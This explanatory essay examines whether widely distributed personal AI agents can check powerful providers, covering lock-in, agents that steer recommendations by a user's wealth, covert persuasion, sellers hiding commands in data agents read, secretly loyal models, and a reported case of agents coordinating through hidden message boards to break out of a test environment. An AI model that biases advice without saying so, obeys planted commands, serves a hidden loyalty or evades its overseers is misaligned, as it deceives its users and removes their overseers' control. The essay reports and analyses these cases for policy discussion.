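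Providers also decide what an agent will refuse to do. Zuckerberg complains in Meta's August essay that a rival's model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He wants agents to share their users' values instead, within "important legal and safety boundaries", but Meta would still set many of those boundaries.

Users can leave a provider they dislike, but an agent becomes harder to replace as it learns about them. Suppose a rival offers Ana an equally good agent, but it would need six months to learn her habits. If it would be worth $20 a month less to her during that time, switching would cost her $120. If she expects to use an agent for three years, her current provider could raise its prices or bias its recommendations at a cost to her of about $3 a month, and she would still lose by leaving. The provider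 can also wait until she depends on the agent before changing its terms.

### Whether distrust will keep providers honest

Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, argues that personalization can create an "illusion of decentralization". Power seems to have moved to individuals because everyone has an agent devoted to their own goals, but the companies that control the data centers still decide which models exist, what they cost, how they behave and how far users can personalize them.

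Brandtzaeg's argument applies more strongly to agents than to most services because an agent's provider can influence what its users choose. A household depends on its electricity supplier, but the supplier can't choose what the family cooks, so dependence doesn't always give a company much power. Competition would weaken a provider's influence if people could easily switch, though it would help less if every provider had the same reason to favor advertisers.

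Brandtzaeg also worries that people with agents will rely less on neighbors, colleagues and acquaintances. He cites research that links heavy chatbot use to loneliness, although lonely people may also be more likely to turn to chatbots. If he is right, people could lose power as well as happiness, because they usually restrain a company or a government by organizing, often through people they know.

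Zuckerberg replies that people will reject disloyal agents. He goes further, arguing that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers must have solved the problem of aligning agents with individuals' interests.

This is a good argument about failures people can see, since an agent that keeps booking the wrong flight will lose customers. But participants in Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had a weaker agent, and subtle favoritism could be just as hard to detect. People also keep using products they have reason to distrust. Brandtzaeg notes that days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million for a fund to address harms from its products, on top of an earlier $375 million penalty. A jury had found that Meta misled users about the safety of its platforms. Billions of people still use Meta's apps every day, so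 wide use of an agent would be weak evidence that it serves its users' interests.

Meta also plans a fully private mode in which even the company could not see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. Zuckerberg compares this to encryption on WhatsApp. The mode would protect Ana by keeping Meta from studying her requests or handing them to a government. But the agent would still run on a model that Meta had trained. If training had biased the model toward certain sellers, it could favor them even if no one at Meta could see her requests.

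### Agents that act on what their users can afford

Agents may work against their users even when nobody has told them to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for the most affordable airfare to Chicago. An agent that knew nothing about the user suggested a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's personal data, it found three emails about finances and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

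To find out how common this is, Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 experiments on agents built on 13 models. They invented 32 users who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each agent recommended five options from a list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programs in computer science. Nothing in the requests indicated the user's income, so an agent could learn about it only from a profile or emails.

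Eight of the 13 models recommended costlier options to wealthier users in every category that produced reliable results. The table shows how much more the recommendations cost on average for wealthy users than for poor ones, for three of the models:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
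| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

Asking for the cheapest flight removed most of the gap for two of these models but none of it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

The agents most clearly harmed wealthy users who asked for the cheapest option and didn't get it. The harm is uncertain when users hadn't said what they wanted to spend, because many rich people would prefer a better seat. When agents had personal data, the flights they recommended cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users than when they had no information about the user, so the agents may have saved poor users money on flights.

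Poor users could still lose in other ways. The agents tended to recommend fuller insurance coverage to richer people, but a poor person with a chronic illness may need it more. They also tended to suggest higher-ranked doctoral programs to richer users and fully funded ones to poorer users. Poor students may need the funding, but some would prefer to see the higher-ranked programs too and decide for themselves.

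Users have some defenses. Setting a price limit in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking access to financial information also removed most of the gap. Blocking other information did not reliably help, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40% when it had no access to the user's job. Agents could infer wealth from emails alone, although the gap in flight prices was then only about a third as large on average.

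Paying for a more capable model may not help either. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall. The small GPT-5-nano found the financial information but used it little, and its gap on flights was only $13.

Each invented user was clearly rich or poor, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiments also covered only single requests. Priyanshu and colleagues did not show that any provider profited, but a provider that earned a commission on each sale would have less reason to correct an agent that recommended expensive flights to people who could afford them.

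### Keeping a user's secrets

Loyalty to Ana also means not helping the people she is dealing with. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents revealed in situations such as negotiating a lease. Each user had private facts that could help the other side, weighted from 1 to 3 by how damaging they would be if revealed. A second AI, which did not know these facts, tried to work them out from the agent's reply. The leakage score is the weighted share it recovered.

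Suppose Ana wants to rent an apartment. The most she can pay has a weight of 3, the date by which she must move has a weight of 2, and her rejection by another landlord has a weight of 1. If her agent reveals the date, about a third of the information about the most she can pay, and nothing about the rejection, the score is (3 × ⅓ + 2 × 1)/(3 + 2 + 1), or 50%. The score therefore measures the weighted share of private information that an agent reveals, not the share of conversations in which it reveals something.

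Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents chose the right option for their user after reading manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements. They then trained three small models to do better on both tests:

| Model | Leakage | Leakage after training | Right decisions | Right decisions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
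| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | Not trained | 84.1% | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | Not trained | 87.9% | Not trained |

Training to reduce leakage rewarded a model for progress on its user's task and subtracted half the leakage score, so a model could not do well simply by refusing to talk. After training, all three models made slightly more progress on their users' tasks and revealed much less. Most of the improvement remained when two of the trained models faced a different AI opponent.

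A model might learn to protect secrets by lying, so Huang and colleagues checked samples of the replies. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them, and the rates were similar before and after training. Instructing a model to be loyal was less dependable than training it. The instruction cut Llama's leakage to 19.3% but left Marin's almost unchanged.

The scenarios were artificial and AI models did most of the scoring, although human ratings agreed with them fairly well. The results are still encouraging for people who use free agents, because a small, cheap model can be trained to protect private information about as well as a much larger one. But the small model is still easier to manipulate, and its provider has to choose to train it this way.

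Huang and colleagues tested whether agents stay loyal to their users when dealing with outsiders, which a provider usually has good reason to want. Ana's agent could keep her budget secret from every landlord and still favor the ones who advertise with its provider. A provider could also use a similar method to train an agent to hide a commission from its own user.

### How well covert persuasion works

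A provider might also want to change what its users believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of these had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

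Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this question could be zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never encountered it. Yet people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

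Participants also rated the covert version as slightly more biased, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's claim that people will abandon disloyal agents. Those who used the covert version sent about as many messages as the other participants, but they were paid to use the chatbot.

Given the experiment's results, a provider is unlikely to change opinion on a policy much just by telling a chatbot to slip in arguments for it. Slanted answers may work better when users are already discussing the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more positively to some of them and in a balanced way to others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income, and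 more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Someone who asked Meta's agent about the effects of social media would be in a similar position if Meta had told the agent to describe them positively.

A determined company could also use methods the experiment did not test. It could train a model to be more persuasive, steer it toward biased sources, or have it promote a general political outlook across many subjects. Promoting an outlook that broadly would give outsiders more chances to detect the bias by asking the model the same questions over time. Even a small effect could matter in a close election, since 1 percentage point of 10 million voters is 100,000 people.

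The result is also weak evidence about a provider's influence over what agents do. To sell Ana a particular pair of headphones, a chatbot has to persuade her that they are good, but an agent with permission to shop can simply buy them. Likewise, the agents that recommended expensive flights to wealthy users didn't need to change anyone's opinion about flying.

### Agents that weaken today's platforms

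The same ability to act could make agents a threat to the companies that now dominate the internet. As an alternative to the platform agent, Kapoor and colleagues describe an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user. Ana's advocate could read her social media feeds and show her what she cares about without the advertising. It could set up a group chat between friends who use different messaging apps, so she wouldn't have to stay on one app just because everyone else was there. It could also compare stores and avoid any that gave their own products an unfair advantage.

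Such an agent could be powerful because much of a platform's power over people comes from the effort it takes to go elsewhere. Checking ten stores might take Ana an afternoon, so she usually checks one. If an agent can check all ten in a few minutes, the largest store has to compete for each purchase. Pattison and colleagues add that agents could make separate services work together from the user's side, without waiting for the platforms to cooperate.

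Advertisers would adapt, however. *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a 2026 paper by Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at the music service Spotify, points out that sponsored placements lose their effect when no person sees them. Sellers may then try to influence the agent instead, by exaggerating the product data it reads or hiding commands in it. They might also pay for favorable data that an agent can't easily distinguish from honest information about quality. Ana would no longer see the advertisements, but sellers could still influence her through her agent without her noticing.

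It is also unclear who would supply advocates. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a company could start by offering a loyal agent and later make it less loyal, under the same pressure to make money. They therefore want advocates to use models that anyone can download, running on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. In 2025, they doubted that personal devices would be powerful enough soon. Until they are, Ana would have to rent computing power, but she could change suppliers without losing her agent.

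### Platforms that keep agents out

Even a completely loyal agent is of little use on a website that blocks it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), a judge found in March 2026 that Perplexity had probably broken computer-crime laws by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's authorization. The judge's order blocking the assistant never took effect because higher courts put it on hold while Perplexity appealed.

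On 4 August, a federal appeals court overturned the order. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the customer accesses the site. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court also wrote that blocking the assistant "would impair consumer choice", and it turned down a further request from Amazon in September.

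This victory for agents is limited. Another law firm, Pearl Cohen, notes that the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and expects the next disputes to be about those contracts. The court's reasoning may also not protect agents that run in the cloud, as OpenAI's dots do. A dot would connect to Amazon from a computer that OpenAI controls, so Amazon could argue that OpenAI, rather than the user, was accessing the site.

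Other platforms restrict agents too. Pattison and colleagues report that the terms of WhatsApp and the New York Times, among others, limit automated access, and that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with it. Some sites block or slow agents without telling users, who may then wrongly blame the agent.

Platforms have some good reasons for this. They have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Many sites also depend on advertising that agents don't look at. In March 2026, an AI agent began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. The volunteers who review changes noticed and banned it, but hundreds of such agents could overwhelm them.

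Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a site should normally be able to send an agent there instead. The agent would have to identify itself, and the site would have to disclose any restrictions and use the mildest ones that prevented a concrete harm. Wikipedia could still ban an agent that flooded it with articles. A store could limit agents that overloaded its servers, but couldn't exclude them just to protect its own agent from competition.

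Some companies own both a platform and an agent, which raises a serious concern about competition. Meta, for example, could admit Muse to WhatsApp and block rival agents, citing security. People would then have a practical reason to choose Muse even if another agent were more loyal to them. Requiring platforms to admit every agent would reduce the platforms' power, but much of that power could pass to the agents' providers unless people could switch agents as easily as their agents switch stores.

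## Whether individuals' agents can check the owners of the largest systems

If everyone had a loyal agent that no website could block, people could bargain better with stores, landlords and one another. Zuckerberg thinks people with agents will also restrain businesses, governments and AI itself. They would then have to restrain the companies that own the data centers where their agents run. Those companies can use better models than they sell and put thousands of agents to work on a single goal.

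### Who has the compute

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organization. Goodman gives a similar figure for the four companies without Meta, but this appears to be a mistake, since Meta alone owned about 10%.

The companies that develop the leading models use a smaller share, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counted in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip:

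| Developer | Chips used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that frontier labs together used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million AI chips in operation, a little under 40%. If everyone in the world had an equal share of the 16 million, about 500 people would share each chip.

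No developer was close to having most of the world's compute, but the leaders' compute is growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled. If two companies started with 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share after *t* years would be 20% × (4/3)^*t*, or 41% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it expects the share of the top two, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep growing for now.

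Governments have a different kind of power. They can tax the owners of compute, restrict chip exports and demand data from companies, and they have police and armies. Under Zuckerberg's plan, the US government would also get new models before the public.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set agents to work on this and other famous problems. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid could do this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's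 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, one agent would need 100 years to do the same work. A user on Muse's free plan would take 25 years to use 130 billion tokens, and a user on the $100 plan would take about ten months. The real difference is probably larger, because OpenAI's figure counts only the tokens its agents wrote, while Muse's limits may also count the tokens an agent reads.

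It also helped that OpenAI coordinated the agents, giving different groups different versions of the question, passing useful ideas between them, and moving agents off other problems once this one looked promising. Solving a similar problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) took far fewer resources, with nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours. A small company could therefore afford some of this work if it had the same model.

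The proof is public, and anyone can build on it. But a company could just as easily direct 10,000 agents to look for loopholes in a new regulation or weaknesses in a rival's software, and it wouldn't have to publish what they found.

### Models that only their developers can use

OpenAI began training the model behind the proof four days before it launched the agents. The company describes that model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the model in its $20 plan.

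Developers sometimes hold a model back for safety. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because the model might have reached a dangerous level of hacking ability. It also paused any internal use that didn't meet stricter security rules. Platformer reports that no AI company had publicly limited its own use of a model before. Without such a limit, delaying a release gives the company a lead over everyone else.

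A developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which could extend its lead. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether this was happening at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

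The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But if progress is now twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

The investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on a developer's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could accelerate other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the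 models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could question Anthropic's judgment about the threshold because Anthropic had let it see private data. A personal agent, however capable, would have only what the company chose to publish.

### A system that improves itself

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that an AI system able to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's compute.

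The arithmetic supports him. If the self-improving system has a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *m* times as much intelligence from each chip as everyone else does, it matches the rest of the world when *sm* = 1 − *s*, or *s* = 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 100, it needs just under 1% of the compute.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other developers and cloud companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. But this would not guarantee people most of the intelligence, because a self-improving system could use its share more efficiently. If people get 80% of the compute, the system matches them once it uses compute four times as efficiently as their agents do.

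People would keep up better if they soon received the same improvements. Suppose the system's efficiency doubles every month, a rate chosen only for illustration, and people get each improvement *d* months late. The system is then always 2^*d* times as efficient as what they have:

| People's share of compute | Efficiency advantage that cancels it | Delay that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times | 0.6 months |
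| 80% | 4 times | 2 months |
| 90% | 9 times | 3.2 months |
| 99% | 99 times | 6.6 months |

If people have 80% of the compute, they lose their majority of the intelligence when improvements reach them more than two months late. Raising their share to 99% extends that limit by less than five months. So under fast self-improvement, how soon developers share improvements can matter more than how they divide the compute. Zuckerberg partly recognizes this when he says the most dangerous scenario is developers keeping powerful models for themselves. But he also says that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, which gives every developer a reason to delay sharing.

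Competition also discourages developers from devoting a large majority of their compute to users. Zuckerberg argues that any developer that doesn't devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind. If so, each developer has a reason to devote more to it than its rivals do, and he proposes no rule to stop them. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI. Giving users a large majority would therefore be a big change, and many of those users are businesses rather than individuals.

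Zuckerberg also suggests that several developers might build self-improving systems at about the same time, and that these systems could check one another. He admits that nobody can count on them being benevolent. He accepts that a self-improving system would pursue its own goals, and considers this safe as long as people hold the balance of power, but such a system could take that power from them.

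None of this is certain. Efficiency can't double forever, and a speedup of about 2 times at one company, where people still direct the research, is far from 100 times.

### Why many agents need not add up to a check

People collectively have plenty of computing power. The 10 million Muse accounts that existed in October come with free allowances totaling 1,000 trillion tokens a week, more than 7,000 times what OpenAI's agents wrote to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if only one token in 100 were newly written, the weekly total would be 77 times what OpenAI's agents wrote.

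Individuals' agents work on their owners' separate tasks, such as comparing flights or planning meals, and are not investigating companies like Meta. To restrain a powerful company, many people have to want the same thing at the same time and be willing to pay for it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this often fails. Suppose a provider changes its terms in a way that costs each of 10 million users $20 a year, or $200 million in total. A legal challenge would cost $2 million, or 20 cents per user. If it succeeds, every user gets the $20 back whether or not they contributed, and no single contribution will decide the outcome. Each user therefore does best by letting others pay, and if everyone does so, nobody brings the case. The provider doesn't have this problem, because it has the whole $200 million at stake and can decide alone to defend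 it.

Olson concluded that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake often organize better than large groups that stand to lose more in total. Large groups that succeed usually do so by making membership compulsory or by offering members something nonmembers can't get, such as the insurance a labor union might offer.

If joining a complaint takes an hour, most people won't do it for $20, but an agent could join for them in seconds. It could also promise to pay $1 only if a million other people do. Nobody would then lose money on a campaign that too few people joined, though each person would still be tempted to let the other million pay. A standing instruction might reduce that temptation. If Ana told her agent once to spend up to $5 a year on campaigns that meet her criteria, she wouldn't have to decide each time whether her dollar mattered.

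Agents might be even more useful for discovering problems to complain about. No user would notice the $2 that a biased agent costs them on each purchase, but if 10,000 users let other agents compare their receipts, the pattern could be obvious. This would require agents that the provider didn't control and users willing to share their data.

Companies can also use agents to organize public support, or to fake it. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. Officials have more reason to ignore all messages from the public as genuine ones become easier to send and fake ones become harder to detect.

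A well-organized group also needs some way to put pressure on its opponent. Customers can leave, workers can strike and citizens can vote a government out. Agents could help people coordinate these actions, but a strike or boycott works only against someone who needs the workers' labor or the customers' business.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this leverage without any sudden takeover. Governments and economies broadly serve people today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a government or an economy that didn't need human work.

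Besides taxes, states need people for security and law. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that treats people too badly risks a revolt, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. The government also depends on officials and judges, who use their own judgment in applying the law. If AI took over these jobs, the government would lose much of its reason to restrain itself. Laws that AI wrote and interpreted might also become too complicated for people to understand without help. A personal agent could explain such laws to Ana, but she would then depend on it to know her rights.

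Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval, so each manager has a good reason to let AI decide a little more. Zuckerberg, however, argues that once billions of people trust their agents, the balance of power will keep everyone safe. Trust in agents could instead persuade people to hand over their decisions.

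Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions will check one another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that solves an economic problem, but people then depend on the government for their living and the government no longer needs their taxes. Only their political rights protect them, just when the government has the least to lose by weakening those rights. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the government that is supposed to regulate them.

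*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while difficult judgments still required people, those people would keep some leverage. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes a stall less likely in the next year but is weak evidence about the next twenty. Strong democratic institutions might also outlast the economic conditions that produced them, as Norway's have so far.

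In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a faster route, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

In the past, people could often stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. When Wolfgang Kapp and rebellious troops seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his orders and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up within a week. If AI systems loyal to Kapp had run the ministries and the power stations, a strike would have mattered far less, even if every striker had a personal agent.

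Forethought, the research organization that published the coup report, lists three ways that AI raises the risk:

- Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- An AI system could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. For example, a developer might train a model to serve one person while it appears to work normally for everyone else.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

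Distributing agents widely reduces the problem of exclusive access, but it does little about the loyal workforce and could make secret loyalties worse. If a billion people relied on agents with the same hidden loyalty, whoever planted it would have all of those agents working for them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their best systems with "multiple stakeholders", but not with everyone at once. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and developers to audit their models for secret loyalties. A court or legislature with its own advanced AI could block an illegal order more directly than a million separate users. These arguments concern AI more capable than today's, and they rely on reasoning and history because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup.

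### The case for spreading AI widely

Zuckerberg's argument is more convincing as a case against monopoly. No developer has enough compute to ignore the others, and rivals have the expertise to test one another's claims. OpenAI had 10,000 agents, but when it finished the Navier–Stokes proof, it learned that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had already solved a version of the related problem for fluids without viscosity.

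Developers also depend on one another. Anthropic rents compute from Google and has agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, now part of SpaceX, although both companies compete with it. A developer that abused its power could lose its suppliers as well as its customers.

Open-weight models go further in spreading power. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the best open model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open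 Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at about four months.

A model a few months old can still do a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so quickly.

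If a provider raises its prices, biases its agent or closes an account, users can have another company run an open model for them. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open models can also help people defend themselves against hacking. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used them to fix weaknesses after a security incident. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future also supports open models for this reason, but he wants them to come from many sources. He says that if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

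The 93-day lag matters more in a fast conflict than in everyday use, because it is long enough for about 25 consecutive projects like OpenAI's 88-hour one. The lag may also be longer than Raschka's comparison shows. Raschka compares open models only with proprietary models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

People who download a model still need computers that can run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 1,100 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Meta's small open model, Muse Glimmer, does run on a personal computer, but it is less powerful than the models Meta offers through its own servers. Open models therefore do more to let people choose whose data center to use than to free them from needing one. They also exist only because a company or government pays to train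 them and chooses to give them away. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

The best reason to accept these limits is the danger of the alternative. Suppose a government or company decides that advanced AI is too dangerous for anyone else to have. It would have to choose whom to trust, stop others from catching up and keep its methods secret, all of which would make its mistakes and abuses of power harder to notice. It would also decide when the danger had passed, and could use its AI to resist anyone who disagreed. Good initial intentions would offer little protection, because the people in charge could change their minds or lose control to someone worse.

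Anthropic's redactions are a small example of the problem. If speeding up other developers is dangerous, the company had a good reason to withhold the evidence. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

This argument strongly supports having several independent developers, open models and many companies able to run them, but it gives less support to the claim that personal agents can check the owners of the largest systems. A world with a dozen independent developers and few personal agents might restrain its largest companies better than one where everyone has an agent from one of two providers.

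### Misuse and loss of control

Wide access also gives capable AI to people who want to do harm. Suppose a billion people had agents that could help cause a disaster, and one in 10 million tried to use them that way. That would be 100 attempts, and if 99% of them failed, one would succeed. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, although imperfectly. People who download an open model can retrain it not to refuse, and the developer can't recall it.

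Open models lag the newest models by a few months, which gives defenders time to use the newest ones before everyone has something similar. This delay helps more with software flaws, where defenders can quickly distribute a fix, than with harms that spread before anyone can respond.

Zuckerberg again answers that defenders, including police and armies, will have more resources than criminals. But a government able to stop every dangerous use of superintelligent agents could probably also stop citizens from using their agents to resist it. His answer therefore requires a government that is stronger than any group of its citizens but that they can still restrain. Democracies manage this today partly because governments need their citizens' work and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode that need.

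The balance of power also depends on people controlling their agents. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asks why Meta thinks anyone could control something far more capable than a person. He points out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. If people can't control such systems, distributing more of them could make the problem worse. Aguirre wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI instead. A pause would have to cover all leading developers, including their private research, to avoid creating the monopoly that Zuckerberg fears.

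Zuckerberg expects agents with different goals to check one another, but agents can also cooperate against the people in charge of them. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate a break-out from a test environment, and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. The incident is evidence against assuming that many agents will restrain one another, though agents serving rival users might behave differently from these, which came from one company and were working on an evaluation.

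The number of different models matters more than the number of agents. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If five models are independent, the chance that all of them have one is 1 in 100,000. If a billion agents run on a single model, there is a 10% chance that every one of them is flawed. Real models fall in between, because developers use similar data and methods. Some also use distillation, training one model on the output of another. Zuckerberg defends the practice because it helps open models keep up, but it could also pass one model's flaws on to the models that are supposed to check it.

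## Ways of providing access that would not widen the gap

Governments and companies can reduce many of these inequalities through their rules for supplying, paying for, setting up and governing agents, but each set of rules addresses only some of the causes.

### Free and cheaper agents

The simplest design is a free basic agent, which Meta already offers. It removes price as a barrier and costs taxpayers nothing if paying customers or advertisers cover the cost. People can still differ in how well they use it and in what extras they buy. Free agents may also be less loyal to their users, because a company that earns nothing from users has more reason to earn money from the stores its agent recommends.

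American broadband subsidies are a good guide to what lower prices can achieve. In 2011, the cable company Comcast began offering home internet to low-income families for $9.95 a month. In *Wired and Hired*, George Zuo (2021) compared eligible and ineligible people in places with more and less Comcast coverage, before and after the offer began. Where the offer was available, eligible people used the internet much more, and their employment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. That average includes people who never signed up, so the effect on subscribers was probably larger.

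Many people don't take up even a generous subsidy. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which the US government started at the end of 2021, took $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households. More than 23 million households joined, fewer than half of those that qualified. To join, a household had to hear about the program, prove that it was eligible and sign up with a participating company.

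In a Federal Communications Commission survey of households in the Affordable Connectivity Program, 68% said they had previously had no internet connection or an unreliable one. About a third of the program's money therefore went to households that already had reliable service. Saving $360 a year matters to a poor family, but the program spent about $540 a year for each household whose connection it might have improved.

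The program ended in June 2024 because Congress did not provide more money. A similar lapse in funding for agents could be more disruptive, since a family might lose an assistant with years of information about its members. A $20 monthly plan for 23 million households would cost about $5.5 billion a year at list prices.

### Equal amounts of compute

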